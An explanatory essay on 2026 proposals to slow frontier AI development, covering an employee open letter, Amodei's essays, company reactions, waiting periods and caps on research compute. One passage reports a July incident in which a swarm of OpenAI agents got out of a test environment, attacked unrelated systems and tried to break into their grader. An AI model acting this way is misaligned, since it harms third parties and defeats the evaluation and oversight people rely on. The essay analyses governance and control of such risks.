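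### What 1,386 employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July, had 1,386 signatories by 19 September, all of them employees of frontier AI companies. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, co-founders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Amodei, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. If all the signatories were technical staff, and if Scher and colleagues were right that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, more than a quarter of those staff had signed.

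The signatories' only request is for the American government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They explain that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

The appeals do not call for a slowdown yet. The letter doesn't specify what would trigger one, what rate of progress would be too fast, or when a slowdown should end. It names the American government as the sponsor of the effort, but not the other countries that should join or the body that would eventually decide when to use the tools. It also doesn't commit the signatories to anything, even though a few hundred researchers who are hard to replace could slow a company considerably by refusing certain work.

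The appeal's vagueness made it easier for people with different aims to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Sutskever thought such measures could work only internationally and could make things worse if implemented badly. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

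Schulman also gave the best reason for the letter, which is that it helps establish common knowledge. If a developer that fears the race believes its rivals are likely enough to slow down, it will slow down too. Before July, a researcher at one company might have guessed that colleagues elsewhere wanted to go as fast as possible. The letter's hundreds of signatures were evidence against that. But most of the people who decide how a company uses its computing power are not researchers. Meta's chief scientist and one of its vice presidents signed, but two months later its chief executive rejected a coordinated slowdown.

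### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei's 3,800-word essay of 12 September took its title from the letter. He had not previously thought a slowdown necessary, and gave two reasons for changing his mind. One, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

The other was an incident in July involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a test environment. They attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the program that graded their work, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

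Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he wants every frontier company to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

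Parekh, a technology commentator, sees the July episode as growing pains, but he credits Amodei with a forecast that people can check because it gives a period, March to September 2027. The forecast assumes that the agents' abilities will grow faster than both their alignment and everyone else's defences. That may turn out wrong, because defenders will also be using better models. But the incident is stronger evidence than most laboratory tests of misbehaviour, which researchers often build to tempt a model into attacking something. These agents attacked real targets without being told to.

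### Whether an incident could serve as a trigger

One advantage of using an incident rather than a benchmark score as a trigger is that outsiders can often see that it happened. A first attempt at such a trigger might read, "Development stops when a company's AI system breaks into someone else's computer without being instructed to." The July incident appears to meet this condition. The computer's owner would also have records of the attack, so the evidence would not come only from the company, as it largely did when OpenAI and Anthropic applied their own thresholds.

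Such a rule is hard to word. Companies deliberately ask models to attack systems in security tests, and an agent that exceeds its instructions in such a test is a borderline case. The amount of damage is a poor guide. A rule that required serious damage would have missed the July incident, while a rule with no minimum might also have caught the milder incidents at other companies, so development would stop often. Amodei was alarmed by how the agents behaved, including their coordination and the attempt on the grader. Someone would have to establish those facts from the company's logs, which takes time. His essay appeared about two months after the incident, which is between a sixth and a third of the time he thought might remain before a much worse one.

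A company that had to stop whenever it found such an incident would also have a reason not to look for one, so it would help to give outside evaluators access to the logs. If every company had to halt after one company's failure, the most careless developer could repeatedly stop its more careful rivals, but halting only the offender would let others continue with models that have the same fault. A compromise would stop the offender at once and give the others, say, 30 days to show that their own agents could not do the same.

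The American government had already acted on one warning, a report of a jailbreak that outside experts said applied to every frontier model. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh. So a government can stop a product quickly, but it may stop whichever company's product someone happens to report. The June stop also affected only the sale of the models.

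An incident can be a useful trigger only if people can recover from the first serious one. People recovered easily from the July incident, which is a good reason to treat small incidents as warnings, but not to wait for a larger one. Amodei's preferred trigger would work earlier, before a model has done any harm, because it depends on what the model can do.

### The three steps

Amodei proposes that each frontier company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies then agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in that order. His term "pacing" does not mean halting training.

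Anthropic committed only to hosting the evaluators, who would work inside the company with desks, badges and laptops and would see how it trains its models as well as the finished products. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editing, except for redactions to protect security, legal or commercial matters and other parties' secrets. They could also say publicly when a redaction mattered. METR did this in November, when it drew attention to the redactions in its assessment of Anthropic, but the public still did not get the redacted evidence. Amodei's outline does not give the evaluators the power to stop a training run.

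For the second step, Amodei wants regulation that covers every American frontier developer, so that none loses customers by being careful. He prefers a series of capability checkpoints. If a model can defeat common sandboxing, the software barriers that confine a program, the company would have to have certain alignment properties certified before release. He considers limits on training compute, or on using AI for AI research, easier to game.

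A checkpoint has a fairly clear trigger, because testers can try to find out whether a model escapes from a sandbox. The exit condition is much less clear because, as Westover objects about safety cases, nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is aligned. A checkpoint before release would not have stopped the July agents, which were still in a test environment. To prevent a repetition, the rule has to apply before a company runs such agents internally.

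The last step ranges from a ban on using AI for biological weapons, which Amodei considers the most feasible, to a full pause, which he thinks unlikely any time soon. The other two steps depend on it more than their order suggests. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for research. If Scher and colleagues are right that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, the democracies could not gain that much time by themselves. Amodei would try to lengthen the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment.

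### Who agreed and who objected

Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through". Parekh also lists Microsoft as a supporter.

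Altman went further than the others, calling the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying that OpenAI would admit them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to act on safety.

| Company | Position in September 2026 | What it would do without waiting for rivals |
|---|---|---|
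| Anthropic (Amodei) | For pacing, within the limit set by China's progress | Admit embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI (Altman) | For pacing, which Altman distinguishes from stopping | Admit embedded evaluators |
| SpaceX (Musk) | Agrees with Amodei | Nothing specific in Musk's endorsement |
| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | Agrees with the direction, wants to work out the details | Nothing specific in Hassabis's endorsement |
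| Meta (Zuckerberg) | Against a coordinated slowdown | Delay its own products over safety concerns |
| Nvidia (Huang) | Against a coordinated slowdown | Huang thinks any company should pause a product it finds unsafe |

Nobody in the table promised to slow research by a stated amount. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring take significant resources. Outsiders cannot check a promise like that, since they do not know how fast the company would otherwise have gone. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models within ten weeks of the essay. Their chief executives' statements are consistent with those releases, but also with almost any other pace.

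Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that companies already have a strong incentive to make their models more aligned, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. He gave the example of Meta's agent, Muse, which the company had delayed over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

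This works for faults that customers notice and suffer from. The July agents attacked people who were not OpenAI's customers for that task, during a test, before anyone could have switched to another company. An agent that serves its user well and harms a stranger might even sell better. Zuckerberg also said that Meta commits a significant majority of its computing power to serving people rather than to a race for self-improving AI. Lifland and colleagues propose to slow frontier AI development by reserving 70% of compute for customers. Meta might therefore find that rule easier to meet than some companies that support a coordinated slowdown, even though Meta rejects one.

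Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, thinks that a company should pause if it finds its product unsafe and that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. So he accepts a pause if each company decides for itself. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies competing to develop AI, and would probably sell fewer if they all agreed to slow down. He may still be right, but he has the same conflict of interest that critics see in Amodei.

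The investor David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". President Trump also pushed back, though companies later signed a voluntary accord with him. Berkowitz saw no comparable change of mind in China, which produces many of the strongest open models. Anyone can download and modify open models, so evaluators working in a developer's offices cannot see what happens to the models after release.

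### Public offerings and computing commitments

Anthropic made its appeal while preparing to sell shares to the public. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company was advertising a market of $30 trillion, meaning all the revenue it could in principle compete for, and had just made a profit two quarters in a row. Karpf wrote elsewhere that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay the offering. OpenAI put off its own offering. Altman said that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

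Anthropic has promised to pay for computing power on the assumption that its sales will keep growing quickly, and a slowdown might put that growth at risk. The company later disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November, Fortune reported that month. In the third quarter it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue.

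Slower research need not mean slower sales, however. Amodei told a conference in September that companies were getting perhaps 5% or 10% of the value AI could provide even if progress froze. A developer could move chips from research to serving customers and earn more from them for some time. But if Anthropic slowed down alone, its customers could switch to a rival's better model, and it would still have to pay for computing. Companies therefore face much stronger commercial pressure against slowing alone than against slowing together. This pressure may also lead a company to call sincerely for a joint slowdown but keep racing until it gets one.

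### Whether the appeals serve the companies that made them

US competition law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Amodei suggested an antitrust waiver in a footnote. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to meet and agree on the speed of research could also agree on prices, or write standards that a new competitor cannot afford to follow.

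Amodei replies that Anthropic has already taken the step it can take alone, and that he wants regulation to bind every American frontier developer, including his own company. Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on its terms. A limit on only the most capable models would let smaller companies catch up, while requiring every developer to get a licence before training would help the leaders keep their advantage. Governments could also mediate the talks, as Amodei suggests, and confine the exemption to safety. Karpf grants that Amodei may be sincere, but does not think an industry should police itself when its moral concerns conflict with its financial interests.

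People who fear AI more than Amodei does object that Anthropic drives its rivals to go faster by racing to build more capable models. Amodei says Anthropic starts a "race to the top" when it adopts a responsible practice and tells recruits to mention it to the companies they turned down, which then copy it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. If he is right, Anthropic could slow down somewhat on its own and keep most of the influence it cites as a reason for staying in front.

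The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) rejects the idea of a pause entirely. It argues that states and companies would have strong incentives to defect from a moratorium, that nobody could enforce one on a powerful government even after catching it cheating, and that a pause that did work would require surveillance of computing worldwide. The point about surveillance is fair, as the draft treaty's inspections of small clusters show. The point about enforcement is weaker, because the threat to resume development can hold an agreement together if the cheater has not already got too far ahead. In the game between two developers, a good enough chance of catching a cheater early made honesty the better choice even without a penalty.

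### Building the tools before settling the terms

In June, the information systems scholar Jungpil Hahn criticised the appeals for lacking exit criteria. Anthropic could reply that it had listed the missing terms itself and had promised to bring policymakers, researchers and other companies together to discuss them, and to publish the results. It was asking for the option to slow down, and people can create that option before they agree on when to use it.

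That reply is only partly convincing, because the terms determine which tools to build. Inspectors can check that nobody is running a large training job by watching power use and the connections between chips. To check that a company is not using its newest model for research, they need to see which model its employees and agents are running, on chips that may also serve customers. The two kinds of inspection require different equipment and access. A government may therefore build the wrong system if it starts before it knows what it wants to stop, although it will start too late if it waits for the companies to settle every detail.

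The companies could have committed to more without solving the hardest questions. For instance, Anthropic and OpenAI could have named the rivals whose participation they require, a date by which evaluators must be in place at all of them, and an initial slowdown of three months that ends automatically unless everyone renews it. Such a trial would show whether the companies could verify each other's conduct, though it would not make superintelligence safe. In November, Amodei proposed something more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a waiting period before a new model may do AI research.

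## Anthropic's waiting period before a new model may do AI research

The law Amodei outlined on 30 November 2026 would require a company that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

### The loop the wait would slow

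Without a waiting period, a company can use its newest model to help develop the next one as soon as training ends. Agents running the model write code, suggest experiments, run them and interpret the results. Some experiments lead to a better training method or better data, which the company uses to train its next model. It then gives that model the same work. If each new model does the work faster, each round takes less time than the one before.

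In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei notes that companies have long used models for mundane parts of this loop, such as writing code to filter data. He calls the extreme case of recursive self-improvement, in which no people are involved, "full RSI". He thinks AI may be capable of it in the near future and that it would be dangerous for any company to do it.

The wait only sets a minimum time between finishing a model and using it for research, so it would not forbid full RSI. On the 61st day, a company could let its model build a successor unaided, unless another rule prevented it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

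### Why a 60-day wait costs less than 60 days

During the wait, the company continues its research with the best model that has already completed its own waiting period. That model is only slightly behind the new one.

In a hypothetical example, a company uses model A for research and finishes training model B on day 0. Each later model needs as much research as the staff could do in 120 days without AI. Model A makes research twice as fast, B three times, C four times and D five times. Training takes no time.

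| | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C ready | Day 40 | Day 45 | Day 60 |
| Model D ready | Day 70 | Day 78 | Day 100 |
| Model E ready | Day 94 | Day 105 | Day 135 |

During a 14-day wait, model A does 28 days' worth of research, while B would have done 42. B then needs less than five days to make up the difference. By the time model E is ready, the company has lost 11 days with the 14-day wait and 41 with the 60-day wait. If it had stopped all research for 60 days after each of models B, C and D, it would have lost 180.

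If the wait is shorter than the time between models, the time the company loses on each model is the length of the wait multiplied by (1 − old speed ÷ new speed). If a new model is 50% faster than the last, the company loses a third of the wait. If it is ten times as fast, the company loses 90%. The rule therefore slows the company only a little while models improve gradually, and much more if they start to improve in leaps, which is when Amodei most wants development to slow down.

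### Blocking models whose safety lags behind

The wait is one of five principles that Amodei wants in federal law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the others. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and again when they start using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Every frontier company would have to allow embedded evaluators.

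The government could also use a defined administrative process to block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this power, although he expects the decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is so weak. He thinks the government would still judge the risks better than companies assessing their own work.

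The remaining principle, "pacing the frontier", would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, summarises it as a set of capability thresholds. The law would block the training or deployment of any model that reached a threshold without matching gains in safety and security. The thresholds could be the checkpoints Amodei suggested in September, such as the ability to escape common sandboxes.

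This resembles the companies' own if-then commitments, except that it would be law and would cover training as well as release. "Matching" is hard to judge because benchmarks roughly measure how much better a model has become at cyberattacks, but there is no comparable scale for safety. Someone has to decide whether better monitoring makes up for a more dangerous model. Westover's doubts about safety cases also apply. Lifland would rather restrict the resources that go into AI research.

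Anthropic had earlier quantified the harm that would justify blocking a model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, a confidential draft that Politico obtained in October set the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The dollar figure is a tenth of the lower one in Karnofsky's criteria for tripwires. A regulator would also have to know how likely the damage must be, because requiring a 1% chance or a 50% chance would lead to very different decisions about the same model.

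Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most of these areas. He also wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz quotes the passage on liability and agrees with it.

### What Anthropic did without a law

Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it has committed to wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh notes that staff may still use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

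Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the adjustable values a thief would need to copy. He added that no incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

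| | Proposed law | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic's pretraining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Training of a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" | Training of a model that "advances the frontier" | Anthropic's own decision |
| What stops | Use of that model to improve later frontier models | The same, with safety and security work exempt | Pretraining of the next model |
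| Who takes part | Companies at or near the frontier | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who decides | An agency may lengthen the wait | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What ends it | 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency chooses | 14 days | Enough progress on safety and security, in January at the earliest |

Some of the company's other measures may matter more than either delay. Parekh writes that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability leads. If they stay there, its research on new capabilities could slow for much longer than six weeks. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse.

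### Who judges that a model "advances the frontier"

Amodei's commitment does not name who decides when the 14-day waiting period starts, which leaves the decision to Anthropic. Under the proposed law, the agency would be the obvious choice, but in his passage on the waiting period he gives it discretion only over the length.

The phrase has at least two meanings. If "the frontier" means the best model from any company, a new Anthropic model that beat Anthropic's previous one but not OpenAI's would not advance it, and Anthropic could use the new model for research the same day. If it means Anthropic's own best model, Anthropic would have to wait. METR's evaluators, who work inside the company, could object if Anthropic chose the reading that suited it, but the terms Amodei proposed in September would not let them overrule that choice.

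*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a more exact design about three weeks before the essay. A company would regularly save copies of a model during training and file a hash of each one with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the company could not swap in a different model later. The company could use each copy only for safety testing until a minimum number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The wait would grow because some faults take longer to find, such as those that appear only in swarms of agents or on very long tasks.

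The rule would apply once any copy was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company could not avoid it by improving in small steps. If each new copy is 3% better than the one before, no single step looks substantial, but five steps add up to about 16%. The company would first judge for itself whether a copy was substantially more capable, and would be penalized if that judgement later proved wrong. In an emergency, the auditor could approve the early use of one copy, for example to counter a model that was already doing damage.

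annawang considered making companies stop training during the wait as well, and decided against it. Companies would then submit fewer copies for testing, and better methods would pile up in the meantime.

A California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), would impose a waiting period that doesn't depend on judging a model's capabilities. Senator Josh Becker introduced it in December 2026. For a period that the bill does not yet specify, the largest developers could not use a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to automate frontier research, or use its output to improve frontier training. Any change to the model's weights, even a small update, would restart the period. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but point out that companies could do their research with models below the limit. Methods have probably improved enough for a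 new model under 10^25 FLOP to outperform an older, larger one that had completed a wait of several months, in which case the wait would hardly slow AI research.

An inspector checking compliance would need the verified compute records that Lifland recommends, even when the rule doesn't mention compute. Under Anthropic's rule, the inspector would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either.

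### How much time the wait would gain

The available estimates come from one model, built by the AI Futures Project, of how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland gives median delays for two milestones: a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could fully automate AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the latest version of the model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

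| Length of wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | No estimate |

The delay grows with each milestone because the company loses a little time on every new AI model. The two sets of results agree fairly well, but this is weak evidence for either, since both rely on the same model and most of the same assumptions.

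Lifland calls some of his assumptions generous. For the longer waits, he assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Congress is very unlikely to act by then, and even SB 27 would not take effect until April. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. On that forecast, a law that took effect late that year would miss much of the acceleration it was meant to slow.

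The forecast is very uncertain. It rests partly on METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by any multiple between 1.3 and 3. In ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026), a related model puts Top-Expert-Dominating AI in February 2029, because it assumes that AI is slow to learn whether a gain in an experiment will have real value. With the AI Futures Project's assumption on this point, the same model gives June 2027. Changing that assumption moves the date by 20 months, four times as much as a 90-day wait does.

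Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals would not gain the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Their 60-day wait gains about 2.1 days per day of waiting. At that rate, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months, and probably longer, because the return falls as the wait grows (their 14-day wait gains 2.6 days per day). The agency's power to lengthen the wait may therefore matter more than the initial 60 to 90 days. In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a nine-month wait.

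In Lifland's model, the pretraining delay has a much smaller effect, pushing back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic is still doing research, and the run that starts in January can use whatever its staff discover in the meantime. Yet Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival even if dangerous AI arrives at almost the same time as it would have otherwise.

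### Whether 14 days is worth having

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is almost too short to discuss. In September he had compared the AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changes the 50 to 85. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would lead to a model that Anthropic could no longer stop. The waits would then delay that model by only 6 × 14 = 84 days, even if no progress happened during them.

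Häggström's calculation overstates the delay from Anthropic's wait, because progress continues during the waits. Gould and Bostock's figure for the same wait is less than half of his. Häggström also objects that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days but will not adopt them unless competitors have to do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Amodei would reject the premise, since he believes that companies can build AI safely and that stopping would let authoritarian states build it first. If he is right, starting with a short wait makes some sense. In the worked example, a company that adopted the 60-day wait alone would fall 41 days behind a previously level rival, while the 14-day wait would put it 11 days behind.

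The 14-day wait is weak as a delay, but Lifland calls it non-negligible and thinks it is useful as practice. Anthropic will have to work out how to keep a new model away from some teams while others use it, when a model's training has ended, and which experiments count as capability research. Lawmakers would need the same answers for a 90-day rule, so the wait will be more useful if Anthropic publishes how often it applied and what exceptions the company made.

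The wait could also signal to rivals that Anthropic would keep to a joint agreement. In June, Anthropic said only that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did. This time it went first and accepted a delay, which is better evidence. But rivals cannot yet check that it is waiting, and 14 days is short enough that a company with no wish to slow down might accept the delay for the publicity.

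*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a stronger signal. One company would stop at least its frontier training runs, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move staff to alignment and products. It would resume if other companies did not follow. Anthropic's pretraining delay has some of these features, including the transfer of staff. But the delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its own safety and security, so it would not last longer if a rival joined in.

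Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no model may help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. He argues that if a company does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model, it should trust them even less when the model is building a more capable one. He also fears that the leading companies will otherwise stop releasing their best models, and the public will not know how far AI has advanced. Under his rule, Anthropic's pause on new releases would also have kept those models out of capability research. But the rule would give a company in a hurry a strong reason to release a model before its protections against misuse were ready.

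In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a waiting period as about as good as, or slightly worse than, a cap on the share of compute that a company spends on capability research. They would ideally have both, because a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has most of its effect later, once AI does most of the research.

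## Caps on the computing power spent on AI research

A cap directly limits the computing power a company can use for AI research, whereas a company that keeps to a waiting period can still use as much as it likes for research with its older models. Under a proposal that Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project published in November 2026, AI companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and an outside auditor would verify the figures. The companies would then reduce the share that goes to capabilities research, which is work that makes models more capable, including training.

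The proposal includes an example of one company's compute before and after the change.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The rows add up to 98% and 99%. Customer work that feeds back into training seems to make up the rest. Larsen and Dean count it as capabilities work, which brings the capabilities total to 66% before and 20% after.

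If the company had 100,000 chips, it would move about 45,000 of them to other uses and switch none off. Roughly 32,000 would go to customers. Safety research would get nearly three times as much compute, but still only about a ninth of the total.

The starting share is realistic. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's securities filing implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more covered free users as well as research and internal use.

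### A start date instead of a danger trigger

Lifland calls this kind of measure unconditional pacing. His example is a 10% cap on the computing power spent on AI research that stays the same throughout the period of rapid progress. Under conditional pacing, the restriction depends on a risk assessment or a capability threshold, so it may apply only to some companies or only in some weeks.

Because the cap starts on a date, nobody has to show that a model is dangerous first, and a company cannot postpone the slowdown by disputing a test result. The cap also slows research even if the next few models would have been harmless. Somebody still has to make judgements, mainly about which computing jobs count as capabilities research. Misclassifying one job lets a company go slightly too fast, which is less serious than a mistake about a danger threshold that could let it train a catastrophic model.

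Larsen and Dean say much less about when to lift the cap than about what should replace it. They think the cap most likely would not prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the time to set up something more durable. They suggest either Plan A (the AI Futures Project's own plan for an international slowdown) or the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If neither is ready after a year, someone will have to choose between keeping the cap and lifting it without an agreed standard.

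Under the August proposal by Lifland and colleagues, the government would adjust the shares as it measures capabilities. Officials would be able to tell from these measurements when the cap was slowing progress more than they intended, but not whether faster progress had become safe.

California's SB 27 also contains a research cap. It would start on 1 April 2027 and apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The bill does not yet specify the percentage, which will largely determine how much the cap slows these developers.

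### How much time a 15% cap would gain

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the runaway acceleration of AI progress once AI takes over AI research, by about a year.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes the work of AI agents, and compute means the chips that run experiments. If a company cuts research from 64% to 15% of its compute and labour stays the same, progress falls to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52% of its former speed. But AI agents also run on chips, and their work on capabilities counts towards the cap, so the cap could reduce labour too. If agents did all the labour and their work shrank in proportion to compute,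 progress would fall to 15/64, or about 23% of its former speed.

The AI Futures Project's median forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was July 2027, according to ronbodkin, about six months after the cap would start. Six months of progress would take about 11.5 months at 52% of normal speed and about 26 months at 23%, so the delay would be between 5.5 and 20 months. This is a crude check, but a one-year delay is well inside that range.

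The check leaves out growth in the company's total compute, which weakens a percentage cap over time. The forecast assumes growth of about 180% a year, regardless of AI progress. At that rate, about 17 months after cutting its research share from 64% to 15%, a company would have as many chips on research as it did before the cut. A cap on the number of research chips would avoid this, but it would become tighter every year relative to the company's size.

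The assumed start date is also optimistic, because only companies acting voluntarily could meet it. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, waiting until SB 27's April start date would use up half of the available time.

Tadepalli thinks limits on research compute would be particularly effective. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli replies that faster researchers need more compute to test their ideas, so the company had a strong incentive to give them more. After accounting for this extra compute, he puts AI's own share below half. His argument depends on how much Anthropic increased its research compute, which verified disclosures would reveal.

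### How companies would disclose their compute

In the Larsen and Dean scheme, each company keeps a database of every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records who started the job, which chips it used and for how many hours. Entries for research jobs also include the code and data, and entries for customer requests include the model. In a sample entry, a research job takes 96,000 chip-hours. If an AI agent started a job, the entry points back to that agent, so an auditor can trace an experiment through several layers of automation.

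The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. People and AI systems classify each job. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. This strict definition avoids arguments about intentions, but it means the cap also limits some useful safety research.

The company might publish its totals every two weeks, with the chip conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If the company had mislabelled a tenth of the compute in this category, the chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions covered a mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. Readers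 would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled from the company's own description.

At first, the disclosures would be part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires. Larsen and Dean want to move them as soon as possible to a channel that carries real liability, such as financial reports, so that chief executives and boards have a strong reason to check the figures themselves.

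### Why other pacing schemes need the same records

Larsen and Dean argue that a policy can slow AI only by reducing an input, such as compute or labour, or by making companies use their inputs less efficiently. A rule against "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal signals that people cannot read, would do the latter. A company could break either kind of rule on some of its chips and misreport what those chips did.

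Lifland applies this to waiting periods. An auditor has to confirm that no internal job runs the restricted model and that no outside customer uses it for research that gets back to the company. The company might also do its research with a competitor's model. Lifland makes an exception for a complete shutdown, because an auditor can confirm that chips are off without knowing what they would have been used for.

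He is probably right about rules that apply inside a company. A rule that only bans releasing a dangerous model is easier to check, but it does little to slow research.

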